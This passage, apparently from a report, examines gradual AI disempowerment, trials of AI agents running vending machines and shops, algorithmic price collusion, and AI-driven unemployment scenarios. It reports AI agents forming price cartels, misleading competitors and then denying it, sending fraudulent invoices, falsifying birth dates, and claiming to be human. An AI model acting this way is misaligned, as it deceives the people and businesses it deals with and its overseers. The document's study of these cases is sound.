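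The two sides also disagree about whether better AI would make agreements easier. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines several communities in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that faithfully represents it. The diplomats might negotiate peace, but they might also race to make threats they could not withdraw, or reject a power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later. He is unsure which would happen and says his view depends on the answer.

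Davidson constructs a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. About 20 companies develop leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so companies that sell truthful AI lose business. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own aims. The few who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This version requires AI systems to remain somewhat misaligned for years, though none has to seek power. Davidson thinks such lasting misalignment may be unstable, since people could assign millions of AI researchers to fix it.

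Davidson argues that people could get more of what they want by delegating decisions to aligned AI that is more competent than they are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. By that distinction, a manager doesn't lose power by following good advice from software, but she does if the software gives her a false picture of the company.

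### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička thinks they ignore reactions that would slow the process. He predicts conflict, political movements and sudden reversals, some before advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

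This is a fair criticism of any story in which society slides into disaster without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that economic and political pressures would make resistance difficult. Who is right could depend on timing, because workers who can still stop a factory have far more power to demand new laws than they would after machines replaced them.

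*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves, since a society that already struggles to agree on facts may not recognise the problem.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, discusses "A-corps", corporations through which AI agents could be held liable. In response to the fear that A-corps would disempower people, it argues that governments can tax their profits and support displaced workers, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would keep their influence once the state no longer needed the voters.

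*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on machines is not enough by itself. A country could let software run every factory and remain in control if its government could still change the software's instructions. Holding elections would not prove that the government had this ability.

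### Where people could break the chain

Several checks could interrupt the process at different points:

| Check | What it could prevent | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human review | Boards giving up supervision | Penalties larger than the gain from speed, and reviewers who understand the decisions |
| Liability for damage | Firms destroying shared resources | Proof of who caused the damage, and assets that a court can seize |
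| Shareholder control | Firms keeping everything they earn | Software that obeys orders to pay out or stop, and courts that can enforce them |
| Antitrust law | A few firms controlling essential supplies | A test of harm that looks beyond consumer prices |
| Consumer choice | Firms neglecting what people want | Buyers with enough income, and competing suppliers |
| Taxes on AI income | People losing all income when wages disappear | Collection that firms cannot escape by moving abroad |
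| International agreements | Countries competing to loosen their rules | Ways to detect cheating, and the participation of the leading AI powers |

In the example with Tarn and its rival, dropping reviews earns a firm $20 million, so a guaranteed fine of $25 million would make both firms keep them. Liability could have the same effect. If unsupervised software did $25 million of damage to other people and courts made the firm pay for it, dropping reviews would cost the firm $5 million overall.

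Antitrust law could help or hinder efforts to keep humans in control. Courts that judge firms mainly by their effect on consumers would find little wrong with a production web that sold excellent goods at low prices. Antitrust law could also stop the boards of competing firms from agreeing to keep human reviews. Lawmakers could allow such agreements, but they would have to prevent firms from using the negotiations to fix prices.

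Consumers would have less influence over firms as their share of spending fell. If people buy 70% of everything firms sell, a boycott that removes a tenth of their spending cuts total sales by 7%. If they buy only 2%, the same boycott cuts sales by 0.2%. Regulators would need to act before that point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

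Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't. They also propose strengthening human influence, for example with AI delegates that represent individuals in negotiations too fast for humans to follow, though these delegates would also have to be aligned.

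In *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, Critch proposes building up industries that care for people, such as healthcare, so that powerful companies have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive and well. A hospital company would have good reason to lobby for clean drinking water, but only while patients or a government could pay for treatment.

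## How well do AI agents run businesses today?

Critch's story begins with software that can manage a company. Several organisations have tested how close today's software comes by putting AI agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as sending emails, ordering stock and changing prices. The best agents now make money in simulations, but most of their real businesses have lost money.

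### Simulated businesses

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 for the location, finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. If the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

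Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in early 2026. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Astra's profit was about $41 a day. The best models keep working at a steady pace all year and buy their stock cheaply. An older model, GPT-5.1, trusted suppliers too much and once paid one that had gone out of business.

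Andon Labs also runs AI-managed businesses and has its own platform for them, so outside tests are a useful check. Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, most models went broke, and a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them.

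CEO-Bench is harder because mistakes take longer to show. If an agent charges too much for water in a vending machine, sales drop within days. A software company that spends too little on quality may lose its customers months later. The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are and has to infer it from cancellations and complaints.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, as the first phase of Project Vend. The store was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

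The second phase used newer models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. Anthropic reported that the business spread to three cities and that weeks with losses largely disappeared. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that a second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items but tripled refunds. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, was among the changes that helped most.

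A similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* failed in December 2025. Its agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters also manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that does well with friendly customers may do badly once people have a reason to exploit it.

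Andon Labs' assessments became more favourable in less than a year. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covered seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and found no meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. In June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he did not think humans could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office. His company runs that machine, so his opinion is weaker evidence than published financial accounts would be.

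### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. The shop's manager, a Claude-based agent called Luna, chose the goods and interviewed about 20 job applicants. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card.

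Five months later, the shop had $61,186 left, according to *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* in the Russian magazine Профиль. The balance had fallen by $38,814, slightly more than five months' rent. The loss may be smaller, since some of the money probably went on goods the shop can still sell. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 managing a café in Stockholm before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

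Other tests let agents choose the business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, another sent mass emails to job seekers, and a third was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on their businesses.

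Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had stricter rules. Three models each ran five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
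|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Their losses totaled $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent the least. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally.

Claude's businesses sold energy reports to builders and printed programmes for funerals, among other things. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on their advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640. Its costs were about $1,710, so it would still have lost about $70 even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill.

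However, 77 hours is too short to tell a bad business from a good one that has just started. Suppose a shop spends $50 on advertising to win a customer who brings in $20 of profit a month. The shop recovers the $50 in the third month and makes money after that, but a three-day test would rank it below a shop that spent and earned nothing.

### How much do people still help?

The agents in these trials managed less than their titles suggest. Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it and let the lateness continue for months.

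An Andon Labs employee eventually told Luna to look for the policy. Luna recommended a formal warning. The employee replied that staff had already spoken to the worker several times, and asked Luna whether the job suited him. Luna recommended dismissal only after that exchange, and Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson admitted that the employee's question was leading, according to Профиль.

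The businesses also rely on people for things that better models alone would not provide. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. Its staff restock vending machines for a fee. In the December test, Astra filed 21 requests for human help and refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. Gemini needed less help, but it twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms. Counting human interventions can therefore make a reckless agent look more capable than a careful one.

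The cost of this help determines whether an AI manager saves money. Suppose a human manager costs $60,000 a year and an agent costs $5,000. If one supervisor who earns $80,000 can oversee 40 shops, management costs $7,000 per shop. If the supervisor can oversee only one, management costs $85,000, and the shop would save money by keeping its human manager. Andon Market is closer to the second case because it employs two people and has staff at Andon Labs watching its agent, although an experiment needs more supervision than an ordinary business.

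Andon Market would be far from fully automated even if it were profitable. People make the candles, stack the shelves and buy the goods. Luna does only part of the management, a job many would have expected machines to take over last.

### What happens when agents compete?

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email one another and trade, but each agent's score depends only on its own balance.

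In an early 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel to keep prices high, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. In a July run, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents wrote to one another under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices.

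In an experiment that Reece (2026) describes in a blog post, three AI agents running vending machines were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. One of them, Sol, proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose 300 people a day buy a drink from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192. Its rivals can cut their prices the next day, so the agreement won't last unless agents are penalized for breaking it.

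### How can prices stay high without an agreement?

Repeated competition can create that cost without any emails. Suppose Tarn and one rival each make chargers for $4, and 100 people a day will pay up to $10 for one. If both charge $10, each sells 50 and earns $300 a day. If Tarn charges $9.99, it sells all 100 and earns $599. But if the rival responds by charging $4 for the next two days, Tarn earns nothing on those days and loses the $600 it would have made. That is more than the $299 it gained, so it does better by staying at $10.

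Keeping the price at $10 is harder with more firms. If ten firms share the market, each earns only $60 a day at that price. A firm that undercuts the others gains $539, so the low prices that follow have to last at least nine days to wipe out the gain.

Software can learn this behaviour by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates how much each price will earn in the long run and updates the estimate after every round. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result with this formula:

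profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competing firms would earn $100, a monopoly would earn $200 and the programs earn $185, the profit gain is 85%. The programs' profit gain was typically between 70% and 90% with two firms, and it was 56% with four.

The programs could have earned high profits without colluding if they had stopped looking for better prices too early. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually went back to the high price. This punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable, which is what keeps prices high in the charger example.

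These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit such programs. A firm could train them in a simulation first, but real rivals might not behave like the simulated ones.

Language models do not need this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on them quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. The result also held in auctions. Small, apparently harmless changes to the instructions' wording had a large effect on prices, so a regulator who read Tarn's instructions to its software might find nothing suspicious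 even if those instructions raised prices.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves. If Tarn sold only chargers and its rival sold only batteries, each could charge a monopoly price without matching the other's.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that such collusion weakens when agents differ in how patient they are or how much data they have, and when more of them compete. Full automation might therefore weaken collusion by letting many new firms enter a market. But if those firms all rented the same model, their agents would be unusually similar, which could make collusion more stable.

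### When agents do the shopping

In an economy run by machines, software would also do much of the buying. Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as restaurants. The best models made nearly optimal choices when the search was easy, but did worse when they had more options.

All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. With buyers like these, a firm that offered a $9 charger after one second could beat a firm that offered the same charger for $7 after three. Firms would then have more reason to invest in speed than to cut prices, and buyers would miss part of the savings from automation. A simple change, such as making agents wait for several offers, might solve much of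 this problem.

### Would real markets work the same way?

The simulations leave out many of the constraints on real firms, most obviously the law. In the United States, competitors who agree to fix prices can face large fines and prison, and emails like those in the Arena would be strong evidence against them. The agents risked only a lower score. Real firms would have good reason to block such messages, but the programs studied by Calvano and colleagues colluded without sending any. Charging the same high price without an agreement is generally legal, so this kind of collusion seems more likely to survive outside a simulation.

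The Arena also doesn't let new competitors enter. Its number of machines is fixed, whereas on a busy street, a seller charging $3 for water would attract a competitor charging $2.

Simulated customers are also more predictable than real ones. In Vending-Bench 2, sales depend on factors such as price, season and weather, and an agent can learn the pattern over a year. Agents may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. To reduce this problem, Andon Labs copies real businesses into simulations and runs them from that point, according to ZenML.

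None of these trials tests market selection over several generations of firms. An agent that does well in Vending-Bench 2 still has one machine at the end of the year, and an agent that goes broke starts again in the next run with another $500. To see whether markets favour firms that reinvest everything, researchers would have to let successful agents open more shops and let the others close.

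## How likely is mass unemployment?

AI could cause unemployment without running whole companies if it took over tasks faster than people could find other work. Economists have no fixed threshold for mass unemployment, but a lasting rate above 10% would be a reasonable minimum. The highest annual average unemployment rate in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis was slightly below that.

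### What has happened to jobs so far

American unemployment is low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts it at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

However, the number of people with jobs has hardly changed. *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million over the year, while the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 1.04 million. Retirements and tighter immigration may explain much of the labour force's decline. Displaced workers who gave up looking could also have contributed, but the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million.

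US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November after adding an average of 86,000 a month from January to October. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that factories have added 101,000 jobs this year and construction firms 95,000, partly because of the data-centre boom. AI is therefore creating manual work, though some of it will end when the data centres are finished.

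Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, while consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Falling real pay can be a sign of displacement that the unemployment rate doesn't show, as in the example of the 100 welders. But the war in Iran has raised petrol prices, so the fall in real pay is weak evidence about AI's effect.

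### How much firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six surveys (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Older figures are much lower partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. Since November 2025 it has asked about any business function.

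In these figures, a shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that handles most of its claims with AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

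The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, or about three jobs at a 400-person company like Tarn. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

Small businesses report similar results. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of firms that had been through the bank's training programme. Among owners who used AI, 84% had not changed their workforce because of it, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. Owners who join such a programme may not be typical.

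### Layoffs blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 for January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Employers blamed AI for 21% of these cuts, or 142,393, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That number was 160% higher than a year earlier.

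Even if all those 142,393 people were still unemployed, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Much of the fall in total cuts came from the government, which had announced unusually large cuts in 2025, so the fall does not show that AI is harmless.

One reason to doubt the AI figure is that employers choose which reason to give, and a chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI, rather than weak sales, led to the cuts. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) reports that some firms are moving money towards AI. A company that dismisses 100 people to pay for chips may blame AI even though no machine does their work. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say employers' plans must name the work AI changes.

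The monthly numbers also depend on a few large announcements. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Also in November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced more cuts than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had more than any other state. One company may therefore account for much of the increase, and its cuts could take years to complete.

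But the figure could also be too low. A firm that stops replacing people who leave does not need to announce a layoff.

### Are young workers losing out?

Weak hiring would hurt young people most, because they are looking for their first jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim the same for workers in general, and the title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement".

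Employment in exposed jobs can end up 19% below employment in comparable jobs without having fallen by 19%. If employment grew from 100 to 110 in comparable jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed jobs, the gap would be 19% but the fall only 11%.

Remote work could explain part of the gap. Many jobs that AI can help with, such as programming, are also easy to do from home. Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are rarely in the office, so firms may prefer experienced workers for these jobs even if they use no AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If AI were the cause, young people's employment would fall more in the jobs where AI can do more of the work.

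### How automation can lead to unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what AI could do to the American economy by the start of 2030. It puts 62.4% of workers in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. The rest work in occupations such as construction and cleaning, whose tasks AI does not affect in the model.

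Unemployment arises in four steps:

1. **AI takes over cognitive tasks.** It automates some of them completely and helps people do others faster. Some new tasks appear for people.
2. **Wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed.** Firms would keep all their cognitive workers if pay fell far enough. In the main version of the model, pay covers half the remaining distance each year.
3. **Firms reduce their staff.** They first stop replacing people who leave, then dismiss whoever they still do not need.
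4. **Displaced workers search for other jobs.** Other occupations expand as the economy grows, but they take time to hire, and an accountant cannot become an electrician overnight.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers at $40 an hour. Software takes over so much of their work that the insurer would keep all 100 only if pay fell to $24. After a year, pay has fallen to about $31, and at that wage the insurer wants 85 handlers. About seven leave on their own during the year, and the insurer dismisses another eight. If pay had fallen to $24 immediately, the insurer would have dismissed nobody, but all 100 handlers would have lost 40% of their pay.

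### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues illustrate the model with three scenarios. They estimate the share of human work that machines take over by multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which firms use AI, and the share of that use that is automation. They then subtract the new tasks. In the extreme scenario, there are no new tasks to subtract, so the result is 50% × 60% × 90% = 27%.

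| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Net share of human work that machines take over** | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| GDP growth, per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
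| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario produces mass unemployment. In that scenario, about 13% of the labour force leaves cognitive jobs but other occupations absorb only about 5%, so unemployment rises by 8 percentage points. Job searches are slow partly by assumption. If a displaced worker normally needs three months to find a job in a new occupation, the search takes about 13 months in the extreme scenario.

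Total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income.

The result also depends on how quickly pay falls. This table keeps the extreme scenario's assumptions about AI and changes only the time that cognitive pay takes to cover half the distance:

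| Time to cover half the distance | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers | Unemployment among all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; pay adjusts immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| One year | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| About two and a half years | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| About seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

If pay is flexible, unemployment could therefore be lower than it is today even while office workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. The evidence on whether pay is flexible is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, but displaced workers typically earn 10% to 20% less in their next job. Unemployment alone is a poor measure of the harm whether or not pay is flexible.

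### How far to trust the scenarios

For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume how much AI will be able to do in 2030 and use a model to calculate the consequences. The scenarios are not forecasts, and the researchers do not say how likely each one is.

The model leaves out two things that could make unemployment worse. It assumes that layoffs do not reduce total spending, so they cannot cause further layoffs by weakening demand. It also assumes that AI makes no progress in robotics, which is why pay for electricians and cleaners can rise so much. If robots took over their work too, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. On the other hand, the model assumes that nobody leaves the labour force. In reality, some displaced workers would retire or study, so unemployment would be lower.

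Another reason for caution is that the publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits if customers and investors believe AI is powerful. One of the economic model's starting values also comes from how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI. But the equations and assumptions are public, and readers can change the main assumptions in an online tool described in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

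Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with 4.6% unemployment. These answers are better evidence of what people expect than of what AI can do. For example, 19% said AI could already run a small online business as well as a skilled professional, but all 15 AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' December test lost money.

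Low unemployment today does not rule out the extreme scenario, because the three scenarios barely differ before 2028. The growth rate of AI use is a better indicator. By the model's estimates, AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. That share would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach the modest scenario's 4%, 85% to reach the middle scenario's 12%, and 140% to reach the extreme scenario's 30%. The share of firms using AI grew by about 42% in the eleven months to early October, but AI's share of work could grow faster if those firms also used it for more tasks.

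### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) reports forecasts of AI's effects on the American economy. The research came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the participants were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

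The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in days, produce prize-winning books and music, and act as independently as a chief executive. Futurism reports that the economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14% and moderate progress 47%, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

The economists also forecast labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 61.8% in November 2026. Under rapid AI progress, they expected it to fall to 59.3% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall by 2050 to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs. Much of the rest reflects an ageing population. Even under slow AI progress, the forecast for 2050 is 59.2%, according to Human Resources Director.

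The labour force participation rate includes displaced workers who are still looking for jobs, so it does not measure unemployment. A 55% rate could mean that many people have given up looking for work, or that many can afford to retire early.

The 14% is also the probability of a certain kind of AI, not of mass unemployment. Most of the economists who expected rapid progress to change the economy did not expect employment to collapse. But less capable AI could also cause mass unemployment if firms adopted it very quickly. The economists were uncertain too. Under rapid progress, the pessimistic end of their range for labour force participation in 2050 (the 10th percentile) was 45.5%. They answered before GPT-6 Astra and other more capable systems came out, so they might give different probabilities now.

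### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed an open letter calling for action. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that Stanford University's digital economy lab organised the letter and that 16 Nobel laureates had signed it.

The four-sentence letter warns that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It calls on leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

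These claims are about what could happen. The letter gives no probability, does not say how many jobs might disappear or whether displaced workers would find other work, and proposes no particular law or tax, so people who disagree on these points could all sign it. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Acemoglu has published one of the best-known low estimates of AI's economic effects, so his signature suggests that economists can want governments to prepare without expecting a rapid transformation.

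### The case against mass unemployment

Sceptics can point to slow adoption. Electricity and earlier technologies took decades to spread, partly because firms had to reorganise around them. Current surveys show that many firms use AI a little and few are changing their workforce. If adoption stays slow, people can retire or change jobs gradually, and young people can train for different occupations.

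Physical work also limits how much AI can change. More than a third of American workers work outside cognitive occupations, and office workers do some physical tasks too. Research depends on laboratories and equipment as well as ideas. Even in the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that AI's help with research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They add that this is probably a lower bound, because their model does not let better research speed up automation.

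New tasks could replace some of the lost ones, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply that they made up for only about half the automated tasks in 1987–2017. If AI created new tasks at that rate in the extreme scenario, machines would take over a net 13.5% of human work instead of 27%.

Finally, the productivity gains may be small. Acemoglu estimates them from the cost savings on the tasks that AI affects. Korinek and colleagues use a similar approximation:

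productivity gain ≈ labour share × tasks AI can affect × share for which firms use it × saving per task

In the modest scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.7%. With the extra investment that follows, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate. The same formula gives about 14% with the extreme scenario's values, so it does not show that AI's effects must be small. Sceptics also have to show that AI will remain limited or that firms will use it for few tasks.

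Small productivity gains could be bad for workers, so doubts about AI's effect on productivity are not always a reason for optimism about jobs. If a claims handler costs $100 a day and software costs $95, the insurer saves only $5 a day by automating, but the handler loses $100 in pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, because it displaces workers without making the economy much richer. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, GDP rises by 7.2%, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

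### Is past automation a good guide?

Economists often point out that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. The common reply is that past automation never covered all tasks. Cash machines counted banknotes, but tellers could still advise customers about mortgages.

This reply is convincing for full automation, which would leave tellers no other tasks to move to, but it applies less to the next few years. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only 30% of all work in 2030, and most physical jobs still need people. Past experience is therefore relevant to the early stages of automation, when displaced workers can still move to other jobs, but it becomes a worse guide as machines learn to do those jobs too.

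AI could also cause unemployment long before full automation if it took over many occupations at once. In the past, a bank teller who lost her job could become an office clerk. If AI displaced tellers, clerks and accountants in the same year, they would all compete for the remaining jobs.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Some disagreements are about the speed of technical progress, such as whether AI will be able to do 20% or 50% of tasks by 2030, how soon it will work without supervision, and when robots will match human workers. Economic data cannot settle these questions, but tests of AI systems can help.

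Economists would still disagree about jobs and wages even if they agreed about what AI could do. Under the extreme scenario's assumptions about AI, unemployment among cognitive workers ranges from 2.6% to 24%, depending only on how quickly pay falls. The average wage ranges from 9% below its level without AI to 30% above it, depending on how easily the economy can add capital. Economists also disagree about how many new tasks will appear and how quickly displaced workers can change occupations.

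Both technical and institutional obstacles can delay the adoption of AI. A hospital might wait to use an AI system because it makes too many mistakes, or because the hospital's insurer will not cover those mistakes. Better technology could fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

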